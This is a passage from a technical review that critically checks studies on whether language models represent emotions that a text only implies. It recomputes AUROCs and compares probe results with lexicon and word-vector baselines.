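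At the earliest layer, the vivid neutrals averaged 0.32, and some scored above 0.5. The average was below 0.17 by layer 7 and had fallen to the 0.04 mentioned earlier by layer 10. Keeman attributes the high early scores to vocabulary that vivid and emotional texts share, which later layers put in context. He describes the earliest layer as the token embeddings, but he recorded the hidden state at a colon that ends every prompt, and the colon's embedding should be the same for every text. The early scores probably come from a slightly later point, after some information about the text has reached the colon.

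The matched neutrals contain people but little vivid detail, and the vivid neutrals don't show any relationships between people. A probe that responds to any vivid scene about people could therefore pass both controls. A vivid description of neighbours repairing a fence, with nothing at stake, would test for this.

### What ordinary text classifiers find in the scenarios

Keeman ran three existing tools on the finished texts: VADER, the NRC lexicon and a neural network trained to classify emotions. He had already used VADER and the NRC lexicon to help shape the texts, so those two checks mostly confirm that he followed his own rules. Only the neural network provides an independent test. For comparison, he used 90 texts from crowd-enVENT that name their emotion, including some neutral ones.

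The paper reports the comparisons as Mann–Whitney tests. The statistic $U$ counts the pairs in which a text from one group scores higher than a text from the other, with ties counting as half. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_2}.$$

Dividing VADER's $U$ of 11,500.5 by the 192 × 192 = 36,864 pairs gives 0.312, so the implicit scenario gets the more positive score in 31 percent of pairs and the more negative score in the other 69 percent. Treating a low score as the sign of emotion gives VADER an AUROC of 0.69. (Keeman labels 0.312 a rank-biserial correlation, but that correlation would have a size of 1 − 2 × 0.312 = 0.376.) The table gives the same calculation for the other comparisons, each against the matched neutrals.

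| Tool and score | Texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VADER, negative sentiment | Implicit scenarios | 0.69 |
| VADER, negative sentiment | Vivid neutrals | 0.68 |
| VADER, negative sentiment | Explicit texts | 0.63 |
| VADER, negative sentiment | Moderate scenarios | 0.58 |
| NRC lexicon, share of negative words | Implicit scenarios | 0.61 |
| Neural network, probability of any emotion | Implicit scenarios | 0.73 |

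Keeman examined the words behind the VADER result and found that none of the 441 strongly charged words in the texts without emotion vocabulary names an emotion. Frequent ones include "block", "wrong", "death", "died" and "approved", and the financial scenarios contain words such as "violations". The texts therefore avoid emotion words as intended, and VADER separates the groups by situational vocabulary. Similarly, VADER scores 0.68 on the vivid neutrals because it counts technical words such as "error" as negative even where nobody is upset. The explicit texts score lower because they mix positive and negative emotions, which pull the sentiment score in opposite directions, not because emotion words are harder to detect.

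VADER's scores often have the wrong sign for the emotion. The median score is negative for amazement (−0.45) and admiration (−0.19), but slightly positive for rage, grief and loathing. Keeman argues convincingly that this rules out leaked emotion words as the explanation. The vocabulary could still be informative, because a trained probe can learn that negative words go with amazement in these texts as easily as it can learn the opposite. The mismatch also provides a test, since a direction that mostly follows lexical sentiment should make the same mistakes as VADER.

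The scenarios contain slightly fewer emotion-associated words from the NRC lexicon than their neutral twins, about 6 per hundred words compared with 7. They contain more negative words, but only 4 more per thousand. Keeman also tested whether words from each of the lexicon's eight emotion categories occur at different rates across the eight target emotions. Six categories showed no significant difference, and the other two, anger and trust, showed only weakly significant differences before correcting for eight tests. These results are good evidence against large differences in emotional vocabulary.

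However, both word lists were fixed before anyone saw the scenarios, whereas a linear probe learns from them. A fairer comparison would train a word-counting classifier on scenarios from five kinds of situation and test it on the sixth. The results on masked text suggest that such a classifier would probably do better than a fixed list. Barenholtz's static-vector baselines are a test of this kind.

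The neural network gives the implicit scenarios a mean probability of 0.439 of being emotional, against 0.287 for the moderate scenarios and 0.236 for the matched neutrals. Its AUROC is 27,032/36,864 = 0.73, only 0.04 higher than VADER's, although it uses context and so should be far better at recognising an implied emotion. Keeman concludes that the emotion lies in the situation and not in the vocabulary. These results support a weaker conclusion, that the emotion doesn't lie in words that name emotions.

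### Why the classifier scores below chance

The neural network's most probable emotion label is correct for 5.2 percent of the implicit scenarios, compared with 82.5 percent of the explicit texts. Guessing among the seven labels would be correct 14.3 percent of the time. A score so far below chance is odd if the scenarios simply lack information about the emotion, because the network should then do about as well as guessing.

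The network's labels could explain part of this result, but not all of it. *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, the network's documentation page on Hugging Face, lists its seven labels as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. None of them clearly fits admiration or vigilance. But the score of 5.2 percent corresponds to 10 of the 192 scenarios, and even if all 48 scenarios for admiration and vigilance counted as errors, 10 correct answers among the other 144 would be only 6.9 percent. The explicit texts also suggest that at least one of the two emotions counted under another label. The network's 82.5 percent on those texts corresponds to 66 of 80 emotional texts, and the maximum would have been 60 if two of the eight emotions had no correct label.

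The "neutral" label probably matters more. If the probability of being emotional is all the probability not assigned to "neutral", then "neutral" receives 56 percent on average and must often be the most probable label, though it is never correct for an implicit scenario. Keeman also found that for most target emotions, the remaining probability is concentrated on "disgust". Suppose the network labelled 56 percent of the scenarios "neutral" and the rest "disgust", whatever their emotion. It would get about 44 percent of the 24 loathing scenarios right and every other scenario wrong. That is 10 or 11 correct out of 192, or about 5.5 percent. This is only an illustration, because average probabilities are not the same as shares of top labels, but the result is very close to the reported score.

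The network may also be poorly suited to these texts because it was trained on tweets, Reddit comments, students' reports of their own experiences and television dialogue. The crowd-enVENT texts are much like the students' reports and average about 20 words, whereas the college-fund scenario is a third-person narrative of 82 words. The drop from 82.5 to 5.2 percent therefore reflects changes in length, genre and point of view as well as the loss of emotion words.

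The result shows that this network cannot label the emotions, but the scenarios may still convey them. Probes on larger language models distinguished the emotions of the earlier 96 scenarios far better than chance, so the text must contain some kind of usable information. To measure how much of it the smaller network captures, we could ignore the "neutral" label and check whether, for example, terror scenarios get higher fear scores than the others.

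### Do readers agree with the labels?

The simplest way to check that a scenario implies rage is to ask people what the character feels. Keeman wrote all the scenarios alone and reports no ratings from independent readers. In the earlier paper, Keeman acknowledges this limitation but argues that the models' near-perfect detection confirms that the scenarios are emotionally significant. This reasoning is circular if we use the scenarios to test whether models detect implied emotion.

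Labels can be wrong even when the writer felt the emotion first-hand. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis* (2023) cites a crowd-enVENT description of organising an aunt's funeral service. Most readers labelled it as sadness, but the writer had felt proud. Some emotions are also much harder to recognise than others. In the smaller collection of 1,001 descriptions, *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* found that all five readers chose the writer's emotion for 137 of 143 descriptions of joy, but for only 23 of 143 descriptions of shame.

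In *Development and Validation of Verbal Emotion Vignettes in Portuguese, English, and German* (2019), Wingenbach, Morello and colleagues used readers' ratings to revise and select short first-person scenarios for seven emotions and a neutral category. Readers imagined themselves in each scenario and chose what they felt. In pilot studies, the researchers rewrote every scenario that fewer than 80 percent of readers assigned to the intended category. They then tested 40 scenarios on new readers and dropped the weakest in each category. Even after this selection, the rate at which 59 English speakers chose the intended emotion ranged from 69 percent for anger to 86 percent for fear.

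We would need similar ratings for *AIPsy-Affect* to interpret some failures. The college-fund scene is meant to imply rage, but a reader might name disgust at the brother or grief over the betrayal. If a loathing direction scored as high on it as a rage direction, the directions might not distinguish the two emotions, or the scene might imply both. In the amazement and admiration scenarios, a probe may instead respond to how interesting the scene is. Keeman recommends separate checks for the positive emotions and for loathing, where dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", may be associated with disgust without naming it.

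The ban on emotion words also covers only the scenario, so the rest of the prompt can still contain one, as Zou and colleagues' template did. Every scenario is in English and in the third person, so good results on the set may not carry over to other kinds of text. A monitor for desperation, for example, would have to work on a user's messages and a model's notes about a failing task, both of which are usually in the first person.

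## Can the implied emotion be read from a model when no emotion word is present?

Trained probes can read the implied emotion from small and mid-sized language models quite well, even when the text contains no emotion word. The main evidence is Keeman's *Whether, Not Which*, which compares 80 explicit texts from crowd-enVENT with the earlier set of 96 implicit scenarios and 96 matched neutrals. Keeman used the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The instruct versions have had further training to follow instructions.

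Keeman placed every text in Tak and colleagues' prompt, which contains two solved examples and ends with "Answer:". He trained linear probes on the hidden state at that last colon in each layer. For five-fold cross-validation, he split the texts into five groups and tested each probe on the group left out of its training.

Keeman used probes to detect whether a text is emotional at all, which he calls affect reception, and to identify which of eight emotions it implies, which he calls emotion categorization. The table shows how early affect reception peaked and the AUROC for emotion categorization. In the last two columns, the probe was trained on one kind of text and tested on the other.

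| Model | Layer where detection peaks | Which emotion, explicit texts | Which emotion, implicit texts | Trained on explicit, tested on implicit | Trained on implicit, tested on explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B base | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
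| Llama 8B base | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B base | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

### Detecting that a text is emotional

In all six models, probes separated implicit scenarios from neutral texts with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000. The small sample of 192 texts does not explain these scores, because a probe trained on random labels would score about 0.5 on texts left out of its training. Such a probe could still almost always separate its training texts, since each hidden state has between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers, more than the number of texts.

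The neutral texts differ from the scenarios in vocabulary as well as emotion, so the probe could be using either difference. Keeman takes the early peak as a sign that detection is robust and independent of emotion words. But the peak could also come from situational vocabulary, since early layers mostly reflect individual words.

The earlier check with vivid neutral narratives makes it unlikely that the probe just responds to rich description. But Keeman ran this check only on Llama 1B instruct, and zero errors in 24 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12 percent.

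### Identifying which emotion it is

Identifying the emotion is harder without emotion words. The AUROC fell from about 1.000 on explicit texts to 0.933 and 0.954 in the two 1B models, and to between 0.981 and 0.989 in the larger ones. Keeman compares these scores with a chance level of 12.5 percent, but chance for AUROC is 0.5, and 12.5 percent is the accuracy expected from guessing among eight labels.

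AUROC is also a lenient measure. The implicit set has 12 rage scenarios and 84 others. If the AUROC for rage is 0.933, an average of 5.6 of the others score higher for rage than a given rage scenario does. At 0.988, the average is one. If the eight scores for each text were independent and normally distributed with equal spread, choosing the emotion with the highest score would be right 74 percent of the time at an AUROC of 0.933 and 94 percent of the time at 0.988. Real scores won't meet these assumptions exactly, but the gap in accuracy between small and large models may be much wider than the gap in AUROC.

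Topic may also help the probes. Each emotion has four scenarios on each of three topics, which for grief are bereavement, the destruction of a career and the end of a relationship. If Keeman assigned scenarios to the five groups without regard to topic, most bereavement scenarios were tested on a probe trained on two or three of the others. The probe could then label them as grief by recognising bereavement. Training on two topics and testing on the third would show how much topic helps.

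Keeman concludes that detection and identification are two separable mechanisms, because removing emotion words impairs only identification. The evidence for this is weak. The explicit set has no neutral texts, so detection can't be compared with and without emotion words. Detection is also at its ceiling, so a small effect wouldn't show. And telling emotional from neutral text may just be easier than choosing among eight emotions. A stronger case would need an intervention that impairs detection but not identification.

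### Transfer between explicit and implicit texts

The transfer scores are the best evidence in the study against the emotion-word account. A probe that had learned only to recognise emotion words would do no better than guessing on texts without any, but the probes trained on explicit texts scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on the implicit scenarios. (For the two Llama 8B models, another of the paper's tables gives 0.904 and 0.917 instead of 0.925 and 0.927, which makes no difference to this argument.)

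It is less clear why the scores fall short of 1. The explicit texts are short first-person reports by many online workers, while the implicit ones are longer third-person narratives by one psychologist. Keeman also pairs joy with ecstasy, trust with admiration and anticipation with vigilance, so the labels don't quite match. A probe trained on reports of trust may do badly on scenarios about admiration even if it does not rely on emotion words.

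In every model, probes trained on implicit texts transferred to explicit texts better than probes trained on explicit texts transferred to implicit ones. Keeman attributes this to a purer emotion signal in implicit texts, but explicit texts are also easier to classify. Most of the asymmetry in the four larger models disappears when each probe is compared with one trained on the type of text being tested. Probes trained on explicit texts scored 4.6 to 6.6 points lower on implicit texts than probes trained on implicit texts, and the shortfall in the other direction was 4.2 to 5.3 points. A clear difference remains only in the 1B model, and the implicit training set was also slightly larger.

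Removing only the emotion words from a text is a cleaner way to measure their effect. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the same crowd-enVENT descriptions with and without the emotion words masked. They used six emotions, so guessing would be right 17 percent of the time. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer.

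| Model and prompt | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, question with two solved examples | 82% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text alone | 73% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, question with two solved examples | 80% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, text alone | 71% | 64% |

Masking lowers accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, so most of it remains. With the question, the loss is larger in the smaller model, as in Keeman's results, but the difference between 7 and 10 points could be due to chance in a test of 660 texts.

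Keeman's probes, like Tak and colleagues', may detect the answer the model is about to give. Keeman found that removing the two solved examples made almost no difference in Llama 1B instruct, but if the prompt still asks for the emotion, the probes could still be detecting the answer word. This doesn't undermine the claim that the information is there, because to prepare the answer "anger" for an implicit scenario, the model has to get the emotion from something other than an emotion word. In the rows for text alone, where nothing asked for an emotion, Maheswaran and Desarkar's probes still reached 67 percent on masked text, so the result doesn't depend on the model preparing an answer.

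They also tested Zou and colleagues' scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote without emotion words. With the text alone, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached 97 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 58 percent after the first layer and 89 percent after the fourth, compared with 36 and 65 percent for the original crowd-enVENT texts. After one layer, the last token can hold little more than a blend of individual words, so much of the answer must be recoverable from the scenarios' vocabulary.

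### From probes to emotion directions

None of Keeman's results concern a contrastive emotion direction, which is computed by subtracting one average hidden state from another. A trained probe can use whichever hidden-state values help with its task and ignore the rest, but a contrastive direction is fixed by the two averages. The same hidden states may therefore yield an excellent probe and a poor direction.

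Khan and colleagues' results show that irrelevant variation can have a large effect. On held-out Reddit comments, their raw directions had a mean AUROC of only about 0.61 across all layers and eight emotions in two small Qwen models from Alibaba. Removing the neutral components raised the means to 0.88 and 0.89. At the layers they chose for later experiments, a single axis accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance on neutral text, so even a slight overlap with that axis could outweigh the emotion signal in the scores. A trained probe could have learned to ignore that axis. Because the comments may contain emotion words, the scores don't measure how well the directions track implied emotion, but they show why Keeman's AUROCs can't be applied to contrastive directions.

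Maheswaran and Desarkar provide more direct evidence. They used Zou and colleagues' method to extract directions from the scenarios without emotion words, then applied these directions to other datasets. For each emotion, they paired texts with that emotion with texts that had another, and measured how often the first text in a pair had the higher projection score. This fraction estimates the same quantity as an AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.

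On the masked crowd-enVENT texts, the transferred directions were right for an average of 93 percent of pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and 94 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Directions extracted from the masked texts did no better, at 92 and 93 percent. Neither the texts used to extract the transferred directions nor the test texts name the emotion, so emotion words can't explain these results.

The test's reported scores come from the best layer for each emotion, which favours high scores. The prompt also asks for the inferred emotion and ends with "Answer:", so the directions may partly represent the answer word. On tweets, the same directions were right for only 79 percent of pairs in Llama and 77 percent in Gemma. The tweets' labels come from hashtags and may be less reliable, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the directions fail on tweets.

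### Averages transfer better than individual texts

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) tested transfer over a much wider range of writing. The researchers found the main axes along which a model's hidden states differ across neutral sentences and synthetic rewrites that express an emotion. They then compared these axes with hidden states from eight human-written datasets, which cover English and five other languages and include Reddit comments, news headlines, German plays and Hindi stories.

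The mean hidden state for an emotion in the human texts pointed in nearly the same direction as its synthetic counterpart, with average cosine similarities between 0.84 and 0.93 depending on the model. Part of this agreement may come from the linear map fitted to align the two sets. The emotions of individual texts were much harder to predict. Probe accuracy averaged 42 to 46 percent, and 34 to 39 percent when the probes could use only the 50 main axes from the synthetic texts. On one collection of tweets, accuracy was 11 percent in most of the models, the same as guessing among nine labels.

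These findings are compatible because averaging over hundreds of texts cancels most of the differences between individual texts. If anger shifts the hidden state slightly in a consistent direction, the averages can agree closely even though the shift is too small to classify a single comment. The lower figures matter more for a monitor, which has to judge single texts. Reichman and colleagues did not exclude emotion words, so their results concern transfer between datasets rather than implied emotion specifically.

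The choice of texts also affects how emotion directions relate to one another. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three sets of stories and four sets of images to extract directions for six emotions from three vision-language models, each with about 8 billion parameters. They compared the arrangements of the six directions using a measure that equals 1 if two arrangements match apart from rotation and scale. The median was 0.99 for the same set in different models, but 0.90 for different sets in the same model.

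Much of the largest change came from one set of face photographs, so two sets of stories probably differ less than these medians suggest. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about Keeman's comparison of crowd-sourced reports with a psychologist's narratives. If changing the source of the material can rearrange the directions more than changing the model does, differences between the reports and the narratives may have little to do with emotion words.

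### What did activation patching transfer?

A successful probe shows that information is present, but as Khan and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Keeman therefore used activation patching, copying the hidden state of the last token from a source text's run into a target text's run. He calls a patch successful if the model's prediction shifts towards the emotion of the source text.

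The paper sometimes refers to all six models, but it gives success rates for only three. The table shows the best layer for each kind of patch.

| Kind of patch | Llama 1B instruct | Llama 8B instruct | Gemma 9B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit into explicit | 75% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Implicit into implicit | 44.6% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Explicit into implicit, same emotion | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
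| Explicit into implicit, different emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lower rates for implicit texts may reflect the models' answers more than their representations, because patching can't transfer an answer that the model didn't give in the source run. Copying the last token's hidden state at the final layer forces the model to give the same answer as in the source run. If success means answering with the source emotion, and Keeman included the final layer, the success rate at the best layer should be at least as high as the model's accuracy on the source texts. A maximum of 44.6 percent would then mean that Llama 1B instruct named the intended emotion for fewer than half of the implicit source texts.

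High success rates are less impressive for the same reason, since copying the hidden state at a late layer may transfer little more than the answer word the model is about to produce. Maheswaran and Desarkar found that patching the hidden state worked mainly in later layers, where the model is preparing its output, and that patching attention or feed-forward components rarely succeeded.

The perfect score for different emotions is the strangest result. Keeman's interpretation is that the patch transfers a general signal that the text is emotionally significant, and the model then works out the emotion of the target text. This conflicts with his definition of success, because if copying from a rage text into a grief scenario moves the prediction towards rage, the patch has transferred something specific to rage.

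His interpretation would make more sense if success meant that the model answered "grief", the target's own emotion. But then a patch that did nothing would also count as a success whenever the model would have answered "grief" anyway. The answers before and after each patch would show which definition applies, and patches from neutral texts would show whether the source text had to be emotional.

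The samples are also far too small to be evidence of a separate mechanism. There were 17 pairs with different emotions and only eight with the same emotion, so 87.5 percent means seven out of eight. (The text gives a range of 75 to 87.5 percent for same-emotion pairs, but the table has 87.5 throughout.) In each model, the difference between the two conditions is due to one failure in 25 attempts. A single failure that was equally likely to fall on any pair would be among the eight same-emotion pairs 32 percent of the time.

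### Layer knockouts

Keeman also disabled parts of each model by setting the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward component to zero. In Llama 1B instruct, disabling attention at layer 9 removed 52.5 percent of the accuracy on explicit texts and 91.7 percent on implicit ones. He calls a layer critical if disabling it lowers accuracy by more than 20 percent. The model had one critical attention layer for explicit texts and 12 for implicit ones, although the paper gives the second number as 13 in one place.

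He concludes that identifying an emotion without emotion words requires processing spread over many layers, whereas emotion words provide a shortcut. This is plausible, but a harder task may fail more easily when any part of the model is damaged. Also, if the model gets fewer implicit texts right to begin with, each additional error removes a larger share of its accuracy, making it easier to pass the 20 percent threshold. A control task of similar difficulty, such as inferring a character's occupation from the same scenarios, would help separate these explanations.

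The contrast nearly disappears in the larger models. Llama 8B instruct has one critical attention layer for implicit texts and none for explicit ones, and neither Gemma model has any. So the knockouts provide little evidence that models of 8 or 9 billion parameters process the two kinds of text differently.

### Do texts group by emotion?

If a model represents grief in the same way however a text conveys it, explicit and implicit grief texts should lie close together. Keeman tested this with silhouette scores. For each text, let $a$ be the mean distance to other texts in its group and $b$ the mean distance to texts in the nearest other group. The score is

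$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones.

In four of the six models, the texts grouped more strongly by whether they came from the explicit or implicit set than by emotion. The exceptions were Llama 8B instruct and Gemma 9B base, so instruction tuning had no consistent effect. All the scores were low, between 0.04 and 0.09 for emotion and between 0.07 and 0.13 for set. The comparison also favors set, because each emotion is compared with seven other groups and each set with only one.

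This is consistent with the high probe scores, because a probe can succeed using a small part of the variation in the hidden states, while distances depend on all of it, including differences in length and in whether the text is in the first person. But it is evidence against the idea that the implied emotion dominates how these models represent the texts.

Keeman's comparison of cosine similarities between the two sets is hard to interpret because the paper's numbers conflict. For Llama 8B base, texts with the same emotion are more similar than texts with different emotions by 0.011 in one table and by 0.001 in two others. The only large difference is 0.107, for Llama 8B instruct.

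Keeman also tested whether implicit scenarios with the same emotion are similar across topics, for example grief over a death and grief over a ruined career. None of the 48 tests, one for each emotion in each model, was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The smallest uncorrected p-values were 0.004 and 0.006, both for grief. Keeman calls these a directional signal, but they are only weak evidence, because 48 tests would produce about 0.5 p-values below 0.01 by chance, on average.

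The failure to find an effect is not strong evidence against one either. Keeman estimates that most of the tests had only a 20 to 40 percent chance of detecting differences of the observed size, and that about three times as many scenarios would be needed. *AIPsy-Affect*, which was meant to solve this problem, has 192 implicit scenarios. That is twice as many as before, not the fourfold expansion Keeman describes, and there are still only four for each emotion and topic. By his estimate, even the new set may be too small for this test.

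### Is keyword-spotting "falsified"?

Keeman writes that his findings falsify the keyword-spotting hypothesis, which he defines as the view that emotion circuits are "merely lexical feature detectors". They do refute a narrow version of it, that probes can succeed only by recognising emotion words. If that were true, probes would not reach 0.93 to 0.99 on implicit scenarios, and probes trained on explicit texts would not transfer to them. Maheswaran and Desarkar's masked texts support the same conclusion with a cleaner comparison. Probes still do better when emotion words are present.

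Keeman defines the hypothesis more broadly, so it also covers words like "urn" and "withdrawal", which are lexical features too. His study compares the texts only with fixed word lists and has no baseline trained on the words of the scenarios. Probes could do very well on all 96 scenarios by combining associations between situational words and emotions, so the claim that emotion detection "is not a byproduct of lexical statistics" goes well beyond the evidence.

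The study also doesn't establish what earlier emotion directions respond to, because Keeman trained new probes instead of testing those directions on his scenarios. Running Sofroniew and colleagues' directions on the same texts, for example, would be a more direct test.

### Evidence from larger models

No one appears to have directly replicated the study on models larger than 9 billion parameters. Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, lists an ongoing follow-up on whether detection and identification use perpendicular directions, but no replication on larger models. *AIPsy-Affect* contains no new model results.

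In the closest work on larger open models, Xing and colleagues combined emotion directions from their three 8B models and mapped the result onto the 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models. The mapped directions corresponded to those models' own emotion directions, and steering with them had the intended effects. This suggests that the arrangement of emotions carries over to larger models, but they didn't compare explicit with implicit text. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their directions on twelve implicit prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but without a matched set of explicit prompts.

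Keeman's results suggest that the gap between explicit and implicit texts shrinks as models grow. His scenarios may be too easy to show whether this continues, because the 8B and 9B models already score between 0.98 and 0.99. A useful replication would use scenarios with less obvious emotions and report how often the probe picks the right emotion as well as the AUROC.

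## Could word associations alone explain that success?

Word associations can explain a good part of that success. Barenholtz built emotion directions from static word vectors, without a language model, and tested them on stories that avoid naming their emotion. The directions identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with 8 percent for guessing. But Barenholtz didn't run a language model on the same stories, so the test doesn't show how much a model adds.

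### What a word ban leaves in the text

Sofroniew and colleagues offer their ban on emotion words as evidence that their directions encode concepts and not just words. Barenholtz objects that the ban still allows the vocabulary that goes with the banned word. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' stories for "desperate", a man faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. The story never uses "desperate", but it contains many words that often occur near that word.

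The same objection applies to the fixed word lists in the study of 96 scenarios. Keeman counted a text as invisible to keyword analysis if it contained at most one valence word and no words from his six emotion lists, which had 20 to 25 words each. Matching words against a list that contains "grief" but not "urn" can't identify the bereavement scene, but a program that has learned which words occur near "grief" might.

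Situational vocabulary is also much harder to remove than emotion words. A story about betrayal still describes the betrayal after we delete "furious", but if we delete the urn, the photograph and the untouched plate from the bereavement scene, a reader can no longer infer the bereavement.

Language models also contain features for kinds of scene that could be mistaken for emotions. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined a Llama model's features, the directions that a second network finds by breaking hidden states into parts. The features that ranked highest for boredom, excitement and confusion promoted words for scenes: "wait" and "patience" for boredom, "festival" and "camping" for excitement, and "street" and "sidewalk" for confusion. These are only three features, and the words a feature promotes needn't be the words it responds to. Still, they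 show that a high score on emotional texts is not enough to establish that a feature represents an emotion.

### Averaging static word vectors

A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, so "urn" has the same vector in a story about a funeral as in an antiques catalogue. A common way to learn such vectors, described in Google's developer introduction *Embeddings*, is to train a model to predict a word's context. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

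Barenholtz used three widely used sets of vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and represented each text by the average of its words' vectors. If a text has $n$ words with vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$, its average and its score on a direction $v$ are

$$\bar w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i, \qquad \bar w \cdot v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot v .$$

The second equation shows that the text's score is the average of its words' scores, so word order and grammar don't affect it.

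An example with invented values shows how this can identify an implied emotion. Three words from the bereavement scene each get a vector of two numbers. The first number is high for words that often occur near mentions of funerals, and the second for words that often occur near mentions of disputes.

| Word | Funerals | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| urn | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| plate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| photo | 0.5 | 0.3 |
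| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With a grief direction of (1, 0) and an anger direction of (0, 1), the scene scores 0.5 for grief and 0.2 for anger, so the method correctly chooses grief. It doesn't need to infer that someone has died or that the second place at the table was theirs. It would also choose grief for an antiques dealer who takes a photo of an urn and a plate, because "photo", "urn" and "plate" give the same average in that scene.

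Barenholtz treats the result of such a test as a lower bound on what word associations can do. A richer method could use pairs of words or distinguish a word's senses and still be using associations. So if averaged vectors reach a certain score, associations are enough to reach it, but if they fall short, richer associations might still succeed.

The bound can be quite low. Barenholtz also used word vectors to predict the locations of places from their names. Averaged vectors learned from Wikipedia explained 61 percent of the variance in latitude and 66 percent in longitude, compared with 89 and 90 percent for probes on Llama 2 7B. Vectors for particular places, which would distinguish Paris in Texas from Paris in France, reached 79 percent on both. These vectors are still fixed, but they benefit from someone having already identified the place.

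### Twelve emotions in 709 stories

Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Barenholtz used 709 from a replication by Foluso Ogunlana. A Qwen model wrote them for 12 emotions, using Sofroniew and colleagues' prompt, including the word ban. Barenholtz built the directions from stories on some topics and tested them on stories on others, so the directions' success could not come from topics shared by the two sets.

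He made two kinds of direction. For a story direction, he averaged the word vectors of the stories for one emotion, then applied the same kind of subtraction that researchers apply to hidden states. A word direction uses only the static vector of the emotion's name, such as "desperate". The table gives the mean AUROC for both, along with results on Reddit comments.

| Word vectors | Stories, story direction | Stories, word direction | All Reddit comments | Reddit comments without emotion words |
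|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.838 | 0.752 | 0.791 | 0.783 |
| Word2Vec | 0.873 | 0.779 | 0.804 | 0.794 |
| fastText | 0.876 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.811 |

The word directions are the most direct evidence for the situational vocabulary account. They gave the right emotion for 28 to 33 percent of the stories, three to four times the rate for guessing. They were built without the stories, so they can't reflect stock gestures or other habits of the writer. They work because stories about desperation contain words whose vectors resemble the vector for "desperate".

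Story directions had a higher AUROC than word directions by 0.07 to 0.09, depending on the vectors, and the 95 percent intervals for these gains run from 0.04 to 0.13. Barenholtz writes that the emotion words' vectors reproduce most of the result. That is fair for AUROC, where the word directions achieve 75 to 80 percent of the improvement over 0.5. For accuracy they achieve only 54 to 62 percent of the improvement over guessing, so the stories contribute more than we would infer from AUROC alone. Some of that contribution may be useful knowledge about how desperate people behave, and some may be phrases that Qwen uses often.

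The model that wrote the stories could affect the results in other ways too. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* extracted emotion directions from two models and compared the second main axis of those directions with ratings of arousal. The correlation reached 0.45 with stories by Gemma but never exceeded 0.21 with stories by Apertus, another open model. Stories by different models seem to contain different cues, so word averages might do better or worse on Claude's stories than on Qwen's.

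### Reddit comments without emotion words

Barenholtz repeated the test on the Reddit comments in GoEmotions. He built directions for 27 emotions from the 43,410 training comments and tested them on another 5,427. He then removed from both sets every comment that contained any of 244 emotion words, about a quarter of the comments. The words included the 27 labels, their synonyms in the dictionary database WordNet, and related forms.

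The AUROC fell by only about 0.01, so emotion words are not the main reason that averaged vectors can classify these comments. But a list built from labels and synonyms may miss words that express an emotion without naming it, such as "thanks" for gratitude or "lol" for amusement. Unlike "urn" or "eviction", these words don't describe a situation. Filtering them out too would show how much of the remaining success comes from descriptions of situations.

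### How much does a language model add?

Keeman's probes and Khan and colleagues' cleaned directions scored higher than the word averages, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the model. Both studies covered only eight emotions, which may be easier to recognise than 12 or 27, and Keeman also used different texts.

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) made the comparison on the same texts. They took 4,000 short descriptions, 400 for each of ten emotions, from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection in which online workers described situations for a given emotion. They averaged the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B over each description and trained probes on 80 percent of the texts. The model only processed the descriptions, so the probes could not detect an answer it was about to generate.

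Their main word baseline was TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. A classifier trained on these counts can't use words that weren't in its training texts. They also trained a probe on the model's word vectors before the first layer.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out descriptions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Nearest average hidden state, layer 11 | 52.1% |
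| Probe before the first layer | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF word counts | 54.6% |
| Best probe, layer 11 | 63.6% |

Word counts alone achieve 83 percent of the best probe's improvement over guessing. With 800 test descriptions, the remaining gap of 9 points is too large to attribute to chance, so the layers add something. The method in the third row uses the model's word vectors but none of its layers, and it does as well as TF-IDF.

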